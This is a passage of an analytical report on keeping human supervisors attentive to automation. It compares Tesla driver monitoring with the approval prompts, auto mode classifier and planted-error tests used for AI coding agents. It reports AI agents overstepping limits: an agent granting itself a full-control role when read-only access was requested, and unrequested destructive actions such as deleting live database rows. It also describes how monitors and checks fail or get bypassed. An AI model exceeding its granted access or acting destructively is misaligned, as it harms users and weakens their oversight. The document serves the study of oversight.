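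*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) offers some indirect evidence from open-source AI projects at 224 organisations. It counts a pull request as reviewed if a person other than its author formally reviewed it. About 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use were reviewed throughout the period. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. This suggests a few prolific contributors accounted for much of the gap.

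Review rates are especially low among "fleet operators", a label that suggests people running many agents. Fewer than 30% of their pull requests had a human review, compared with about 50% in early 2024. But even that earlier rate, from before agents came into use, was well below the usual 80%, so these contributors may always have worked with less review than others. The measure also leaves out their own reading. Someone could check every line her agents wrote, and the code would still count as unreviewed if no colleague looked at it.

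Researchers could measure the effect directly by planting the same errors in the work of one, three or ten agents and comparing the share of errors users catch. They would also have to record how much work users finish, since a person with ten agents might catch a smaller share of errors and still get more good work done.

### Actions that can't be undone

Time after a mistake helps only if the user can still repair the damage. In *Task-State Governance*, Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026) distinguish actions that an agent can fully reverse, actions whose effects it can only counteract, and irreversible actions. Their example is a user who asks an agent to postpone a project briefing by a day without changing a flight booking.

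If the agent moves the calendar entry to the wrong day, the user can move it back. If it also announces the wrong day to the team, she can send a correction, but colleagues may already have changed their plans. If it cancels a flight that can't be refunded or rebooked, she gains nothing by noticing after a minute rather than a week. The same is true of completed payments and permanently deleted archives.

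The same action can be harmless in one setting and irreversible in another. Deleting a folder is easy to undo if there is a recent backup. If an agent uploads code to the wrong private location, the user can delete the copy. But if the location is public and the code contains a password, strangers may copy the password before she notices, and deleting the file won't make the password secret again.

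Some agents can't undo even reversible actions. Yang, Pu and colleagues tested TaskVM, their tool for tracking and reversing an agent's actions, on a benchmark of tasks across several applications. TaskVM succeeded in four of the six trials that required restoring an earlier state. Two other agents running the same model failed all eight of theirs because they had no restore command. The numbers are small and the agents didn't complete identical sets of trials, but users shouldn't assume that an undo button will work.

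In a separate experiment, 37 people used TaskVM and an ordinary chat interface with replayed agent runs, so the outcomes were the same with both. They felt more able to recover from mistakes with TaskVM and trusted it more. That trust may be reasonable if recovery really is easier. It could also lead people to check less before actions the tool can't reverse, although the experiment didn't test this.

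When an action is irreversible, the supervisor's time is useful only before the agent acts. If the agent stops and waits for her, she can take an hour to decide. With auto-approve on, the agent may issue a command and delete the data within a second. She then has less time than the driver of a drifting car, who can see the drift before the car hits something.

Anthropic estimated that one in 125 actions taken through its public interface was irreversible. At that rate, 20 agents that each acted every five seconds would take about 115 irreversible actions an hour. One person could review each one for ten seconds, which would take 19 minutes of the hour. But the agents would have to recognise those actions and wait for an answer, and many decisions might need more than ten seconds.

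### Does personal risk keep people attentive?

A driver who stops paying attention may be hurt, while an inattentive supervisor of an agent is more likely to lose an afternoon's work or harm customers she will never meet. If fear of injury keeps drivers alert, users of agents could become more complacent than drivers, even though they have more time to act.

Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, tested how people respond to risk in a driving simulator. Forty participants drove the same 33 km of motorway three times with a Level 3 system and could watch YouTube on a tablet. The first drive was in sunshine and the system worked well. In the second there was heavy rain, the car swerved slightly towards the lane marking four times, and the researchers told participants that half of their payment depended on how they drove. (Everyone received the full amount in the end.)

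Average trust fell from 5.7 on the safer drive to 3.8 on the riskier one, on a seven-point scale. Participants took control an average of 3.3 times on the riskier drive, up from 1.3, and looked at the video 27% of the time, down from 42%. Everyone did the safer drive first, so the order could have affected the results. Ebinger and colleagues argue that people usually trust automation more as they use it, which would have made the fall in trust harder to detect.

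The experiment supports the idea that people pay more attention when they can see signs of danger. It doesn't show that personal risk keeps them attentive, because nobody could be injured, and the rain, the swerves and the money all changed together. The swerves alone would have been a good reason to watch the road, since they were a sign the system might fail. To isolate the effect of personal risk, researchers would have to keep the system's behaviour the same and vary only whether a mistake harmed the participant, someone else or nobody.

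The extra attention after a failure was also brief. On the third drive, the car swerved into the neighbouring lane twice, for about 20 seconds each time. Trust fell by about a third after a failure, whether the failures came early or late in the drive. Participants who experienced them early regained their trust before the end and went back to monitoring about as much as before. That may have been too soon, because two such failures in one short drive are a strong reason to keep watching.

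Physical danger doesn't always make people take control either. In *Do you trust me?*, Britten, Johns and colleagues (2023) put people in a real car on a test track. The car appeared to drive itself, but an experimenter was controlling it from the back seat. Only two of 34 participants intervened when it braked or swerved to avoid a cardboard box that had been hidden from view. The car handled the situation safely, so nobody needed to intervene, and participants knew that someone in the back could take over. The result therefore shows that most were willing to leave the car in control, but not that they would have missed a real failure.

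Drivers' own accounts are stronger evidence that personal risk isn't enough to keep people attentive. The Tesla owner who went 44 miles without looking up and the drivers who nodded off were risking their lives. Someone may care a great deal about getting hurt and still relax if she thinks the chance of a crash is close to zero.

Users of agents may get even fewer cues than drivers. Rain and swerving warn a driver of danger, but a command to delete a database can look the same whether the database holds test data or the records of thousands of customers. The user may also bear little of the loss. In the earlier checking example, the break-even loss was about 11 hours of work. If she bore a tenth of the damage and counted only that, the break-even loss would rise to about 110 hours. An employer could change that by holding her responsible for the damage, but would also have to give her enough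 time to check.

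## Do reminders, approval prompts and automatic checks help?

People supervising automation don't reliably stay attentive, even when they have time to spare or are personally at risk, so companies add safeguards. Cars remind drivers to hold the wheel or watch the road, and AI agents stop to ask for permission. More recently, software has begun to approve some of these requests automatically. Reminders and prompts rely on signals a machine can detect, such as a slight turn of the wheel or a click, which people can give without paying attention.

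### A month of reminders

*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) reports on the Autopilot trial run by IIHS and MIT, in which 14 people who had never used partial automation each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. At the time, Autopilot monitored attention only through a sensor that registered turning force on the steering wheel.

If the sensor detected too little force, the car silently showed a small icon, a written instruction and a flashing blue light. If the driver didn't respond, the car added one tone, then two, then a continuous tone while it slowed down. The driver then couldn't use the steering automation again on that trip, which the researchers call a lockout. Drivers could stop the sequence earlier by nudging the wheel, turning a dial on it or pressing a stalk.

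The 14 drivers set off 3,858 alerts in 12,161 miles with Autopilot on. All but 72 ended at the silent first stage. The rates in the table come from the study's statistical model.

| Week | Initial reminders per 1,000 miles | Escalated alerts per 1,000 miles | Lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

From the first week to the fourth, initial reminders rose by 26% (95% confidence interval 15% to 38%). Escalations fell by 64%, but only 47 occurred in those two weeks, so the true fall could be from 23% to 83%.

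One driver had 12 of the 16 lockouts, three others had the remaining four, and ten had none. The fall in lockouts therefore mostly reflects one driver's behavior. Mueller and colleagues conclude that lockouts deter people who are prone to misusing the system, which is plausible but hard to establish from so few drivers. Three of the four drivers who were locked out tried to switch Autopilot back on afterward, two of them within two seconds, so they may not have understood the message.

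### What drivers learned from the reminders

Drivers learned to stop the alerts before they escalated, but they didn't become more attentive around them. Mueller and colleagues examined the period from ten seconds before each alert to ten seconds after it. Around initial reminders, the share of time drivers had both hands off the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in week 4 than in week 1. Their glances away from both the road and the car's display rose by 9 points, and so did the time they spent on activities unrelated to driving. If their hands were off the wheel when an alert began, they still took about 2.8 seconds to put one back, but they let go again about a second sooner after the alert stopped than they had in week 1.

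The 26% rise in reminders probably understates how much more often drivers let go of the wheel. In week 1, drivers had a hand on the wheel at the start of 80% of reminders and presumably weren't turning it enough. By week 4, this share had fallen to 43%. Combined with the rates in the table, these shares imply that reminders with both hands off the wheel rose from about 52 to about 189 per 1,000 miles, while reminders with a hand on the wheel fell from about 210 to 142. Drivers seem to have learned how to hold the wheel so that the sensor detected their hands, and how long they could let go. This estimate is rough because some footage was too poor to show the drivers' hands and a few drivers set off a large share of the reminders.

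The reminders also drew drivers' eyes to the screen. Just before an initial reminder, drivers were looking at the road, windows or mirrors 77% of the time. During the reminder this fell to 56%, while glances at the display rose from 12% to 32%. This car shows all visual alerts on a central screen, so drivers who were watching the road had to look away to read them.

Whether the new habits were more dangerous depends partly on how long each lapse lasted. Suppose a driver needs two seconds to react once she looks up, and a failure becomes dangerous after four. She can look away for two seconds at a time and still react to every such failure, but if she looks away for 20 seconds, she will react too late to any that begins in the first 18. So many short lapses are safer than a few long ones if failures develop slowly. If a failure leaves her only two seconds, any lapse is dangerous. IIHS adds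 that short lapses can become so frequent that the moments of attention between them have little value.

The trial had no comparison group without reminders. Distraction also grew among some of the Volvo drivers, so it might have grown faster among the Tesla drivers if they had received no reminders. Mueller and colleagues suggest that alerts should start earlier, escalate faster and adapt to how often a driver has recently set them off, but didn't test such a design. Their data come only from the seconds around alerts, so they don't measure how attentive drivers were during the rest of each trip.

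### Cameras instead of steering sensors

Tesla's cars now also monitor attention with a camera facing the driver. This is an improvement in principle, because the camera can detect when a driver is looking at a phone instead of the road. But Volvo's test-track crashes showed that looking at the road isn't enough either.

Some drivers also get past the camera. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) describes an NBC News investigation that found 43 videos of Tesla owners asleep or otherwise distracted at the wheel, and 13 citations issued to drivers in California. One owner told NBC that he sleeps while FSD is running. "As it's gotten better, the taboo has fallen away," he said. Drivers in interviews likewise described growing more confident as visible errors became rarer.

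On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, the driver reportedly told investigators he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on. Investigators had not confirmed that the system was active. If his account is right, either the driver monitoring didn't detect that he was asleep or its warnings didn't wake him in time.

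These cases show that drivers can sleep in cars with camera monitoring, but not how often they do or how many the monitoring has woken. The forty-three videos could show a few dozen reckless owners among many thousands of careful ones, or only the few sleeping drivers whom somebody happened to film. To find out whether cameras work better than steering sensors, researchers would have to film drivers with each kind of monitoring over the same period and assess their attention without relying on the car's own system.

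The content of the reminder also matters. Popa reports that US congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi has questioned a message that encourages drivers to "stay focused with FSD" when the car detects that they are drowsy. A drowsy driver who follows that advice switches from driving to supervising, which involves less to do and may make it even harder to stay awake.

### Tesla's claim that its drivers pay attention

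Tesla gives a more favourable account in *Article 39*, a collection of evidence supporting its application for exemptions from European rules. It covers 513 million lane changes that FSD made in North America in late 2025. The car warned the driver to pay attention or hold the wheel in the seven seconds before 2.5% of these lane changes, and specifically asked for eyes on the road before 0.6%. Tesla considers this evidence of "high driver attentiveness".

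The figures count warnings, so any inattention that the monitoring missed counts as attention. A low percentage of seven-second windows also doesn't show that warnings are rare. If the moments before lane changes were typical of the whole drive, which they may not be, 2.5% would mean a warning about every four and a half minutes, or 13 an hour.

Tesla also compared where drivers looked in the five seconds before 28,307 lane changes in Europe. Before moves to the right, 91.8% of drivers using FSD made at least one relevant check, against 81.4% of those driving manually. Before moves to the left, the figures were 92.4% and 90.7%. Tesla calls this strong evidence against complacency. The drivers were from its engineering fleet, not ordinary owners, though Tesla says drives with people who weren't trained safety drivers gave consistent results. The monitoring software itself classified where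 drivers were looking, and a glance at the car's screen counted as a relevant check.

On motorways, Tesla's monitoring detected 0.44 signs of fatigue per 1,000 miles with FSD on and 1.34 without it. FSD may make driving less tiring, but Tesla acknowledges that its fleet-wide comparisons don't control for time of day, weather or traffic. If drivers use FSD mostly in daytime, they would seem more alert with it on even if it had no effect on fatigue. The figures would also leave out any sleeping drivers the camera failed to detect.

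Tesla has an interest in how regulators interpret these numbers. One of the exemptions it seeks would let the car start a lane change even if it has just warned the driver for inattention. The Dutch regulator approved FSD in April 2026, and drivers there must pass a tutorial and a quiz before they can switch it on. EU member states may vote on 15 December, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *Q&A* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data*, describes a Reuters review in which researchers said that safety figures Tesla had shown to Swedish and Dutch regulators were misleading, which is a good reason to wait for independent measurements of attention too.

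### What a 97% approval rate can't show

Unlike an attention reminder, an agent's permission prompt gives the supervisor a specific decision to make. But users of Claude Code approve 97% of these prompts, and Anthropic suspects that many do so by reflex.

The approval rate is a poor measure of whether users catch dangerous steps. Suppose that of 1,000 prompts, one proposes a dangerous step and 29 propose harmless steps that the user would rather do differently. A careful user refuses all 30 and approves 97.0%. Another user refuses the 29 but misses the dangerous one, so she approves 97.1%. Missing the dangerous step changes the rate by only a tenth of a percentage point, far less than an ordinary change in the work would. An employer who set a target for refusals to improve supervision would mostly get more refusals of harmless steps.

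Better evidence comes from prompts whose right answer is known, such as the planted commands that Anthropic's testers mostly missed. Users' settings are also informative, because a prompt can't help someone who no longer sees it. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point either switched to the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Tesla drivers did something similar when they learned what would satisfy the steering sensor.

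### Would fewer questions get more thought?

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they evidently don't approve everything out of habit. A plan deals with what the user wants from the whole task, whereas an approval prompt may cover only a small step, such as listing the files in a folder. Rejecting a bad plan early can also save a lot of work.

Asking less often would also give users more time to consider each prompt. A typical session of about 40 actions could produce 40 prompts, so a user willing to spend 200 seconds on approvals would have five seconds for each. That would rise to 50 seconds if the agent asked only about the four most serious actions.

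Fewer questions could also make her expect trouble more often. In an earlier example, one action in 2,000 was harmful, but one in 16 of the irreversible actions was. If she saw only the irreversible ones, harmful actions would no longer be rare targets. If she saw every action, then by the rule for visual searches, to make as few mistakes as possible, she should refuse one only if what she sees is at least 1,999 times as likely with a harmful action as with a harmless one. If she saw only the irreversible actions, that threshold would fall to 15 times.

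These are reasons to expect an improvement, but the high rejection rate for plans doesn't demonstrate one, because most rejections probably reflect disagreement about the work. Agents also sometimes depart from their plans. Grouping many commands into one prompt could even make a dangerous one easier to overlook. An experiment could test this by giving all users the same task and the same planted command, then showing half of them a prompt for each command and the rest a few selected or grouped prompts.

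Cutting the number of prompts also has limited benefit on its own. Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, before they had seen many prompts. If shorter sessions just kept the detection rate at that level, about five in six dangerous commands would still get through.

### Letting software approve each action

Auto mode, Anthropic's alternative, makes most of these decisions for the user. A classifier (a model that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable ones) checks each action before the agent carries it out. It looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's working environment. Acceptable actions go ahead without a prompt. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking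 the user for approval.

The classifier can compare an action with what the user asked for. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude chose a role with full control of the account. Auto mode detected the mismatch. A user unfamiliar with the role names might well have approved the choice. This is one of three successes that Anthropic selected, so it doesn't show how often the check helps.

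On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. People who had set a different default kept it, and Enterprise customers had to opt in at first. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

Anthropic ran auto mode on the same dangerous commands that it had planted in front of 1,053 testers. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%, and its performance didn't decline as sessions got longer. The published counts imply this overlap with the testers' decisions:

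| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Adding a person's approval to auto mode would have helped very little in this experiment. Testers stopped six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, which would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. If their mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have stopped about 16, so some commands were evidently hard for both. A person who saw only a few doubtful cases might do better than testers who clicked through dozens of prompts, but the experiment didn't test this.

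The 89% is also hard to judge without a false-alarm rate, since software that blocked every command would have caught all 1,053 and been useless. Anthropic doesn't say how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in the experiment. At Gusto, one of its customers, about 10% of sessions included at least one block. Anthropic presents this as a sign that the check is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks, but that conclusion depends on how many of the blocks were justified.

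A better check can also encourage people to use the agent more. The testers let through 910 dangerous commands and auto mode let through 116, so a user would have to give the agent almost eight times as much work before auto mode missed as many. Anthropic reports that people who use auto mode on its Team and Enterprise plans produce about 25% more pull requests. With that increase, total misses would still fall sharply if the catch rates held in ordinary work, but they may not, because the planted commands were clearly dangerous and real mistakes can be subtler.

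### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also studied actual use in May and June 2026, using sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model rated the severity of any harm from 0 to 10 and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A 7 meant harm on the level of deleting rows from a live database. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

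This comparison doesn't show how common serious harm was across all sessions. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each kind. If the safety systems had flagged 1,000 in each group, there would have been 63 harmful sessions with manual approval and 24 with auto mode. But if they had flagged 3,000 auto mode sessions, perhaps because longer runs contain more that looks suspicious, there would have been 72 harmful sessions with auto mode. Auto mode's advantage disappears if its sessions are more than about 2.6 times as likely to be flagged as those with manual approval, and Anthropic doesn't report what share of each group was flagged.

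Users also chose whether to turn auto mode on, and those who did may have done less risky work or had employers who gave their agents less access. Using a model to rate sessions let Anthropic cover more of them than people could have read, but the model, like human readers, would have missed any harm that the transcripts didn't show.

Anthropic benefits commercially when customers let its agents run longer, and it chose the sessions, the commands and the severity scale. That doesn't make the figures false, and the 75-point difference in the controlled experiment is too large for a small bias to explain. An independent group could repeat the test with its own commands and also count false alarms. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

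Even a perfect auto mode would leave most of the supervisor's job undone, because it judges whether an action is dangerous, not whether the work is right. A function that fails to subtract refunds involves no destructive command, so it shouldn't trigger the classifier. Automatic emergency braking in a car is similarly limited. It can prevent some crashes whether or not the driver is attentive, but it won't keep her on the right route. If users read less of the finished work because of the automatic check, auto mode could reduce harm from dangerous actions but increase harm from undetected mistakes. Anthropic's figures don't cover this possibility.

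### Planted errors

Mitchell and colleagues list more than 20 ways to support people who supervise agents. They draw most of these from earlier research, add two of their own and report no trials. Automatic checks are the best tested of these measures for agents, because of Anthropic's test of auto mode.

Employers can also plant known errors in an agent's work to see whether the reviewer notices. Some airport X-ray systems similarly insert fake images of weapons into scans of real bags. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an employer could give a reviewer who misses a planted error a break, a different task or more training.

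Planted errors could also improve attention directly by making failures less rare. Extra targets had this effect in the letter-search experiments, but the benefit depended on which letter the researchers added. A company that planted only destructive commands might therefore do little to help reviewers notice leaked passwords. Planted errors must also be harmless if someone approves them, as Anthropic's were.

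Testing one person this way takes many planted errors. A reviewer who catches five out of ten could have a true catch rate anywhere from 19% to 81%. For one who catches 50 out of 100, the range narrows to 40–60%. A team of 20 could reach 100 errors with five each, and the company would learn how well the team reviews but not which members need help.

Companies could also monitor reviewers for signs of fading attention, such as shorter reviews with no change in the approval rate. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is workplace surveillance and that people adapt to whatever an employer measures. A reviewer who knows short reviews count against her can leave the window open while she does something else, as a driver can nudge the wheel without looking up.

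### Breaks, rotation and the reviewer's role

Mitchell and colleagues also propose enforced breaks, moving people between tasks and dividing long supervision jobs into shifts. There is some indirect support for this, since people in the flight simulator missed more failures towards the end of half an hour, and Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session. But neither experiment included breaks or replacements, so we can't tell from them how much either would help. Rotation could do harm if the new reviewer doesn't know what the agent was supposed to do. A company could test this by planting the same errors before and after a handover.

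Regular work without AI is meant instead to preserve the skills that supervising it may weaken. It won't necessarily help a skilled person supervise well when they're tired.

Other measures make people think before they approve. A user might have to write down her own answer before seeing the agent's, or state the assumption her approval rests on. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people tend to dislike systems that reduce overreliance, so users may switch these measures off if they can. The measures could also become routine, and a developer who must type a reason 40 times a day may soon type the same one each time. Alertness after a visible failure seems to fade quickly, and questions that surprise people in the first week may similarly lose most of their effect by the tenth week.

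Finally, employers could change who reviews work and what they reward. Mitchell and colleagues want reviewers to have relevant expertise and no personal benefit from approving the work. They would also remove targets that reward volume. The software company set a similar target when it aimed to double its merged pull requests per engineer, although its figures don't show whether the target made reviews worse.

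Gaube and colleagues say the conditions for effective human oversight are not yet understood, and warn that badly arranged oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. Someone who has to review 60 pull requests by the end of the day is in that position, even if she gets reminders. A company could test the effect of volume targets by dropping them for half its teams, planting the same errors in the work every team reviews, and comparing how many each half catches.
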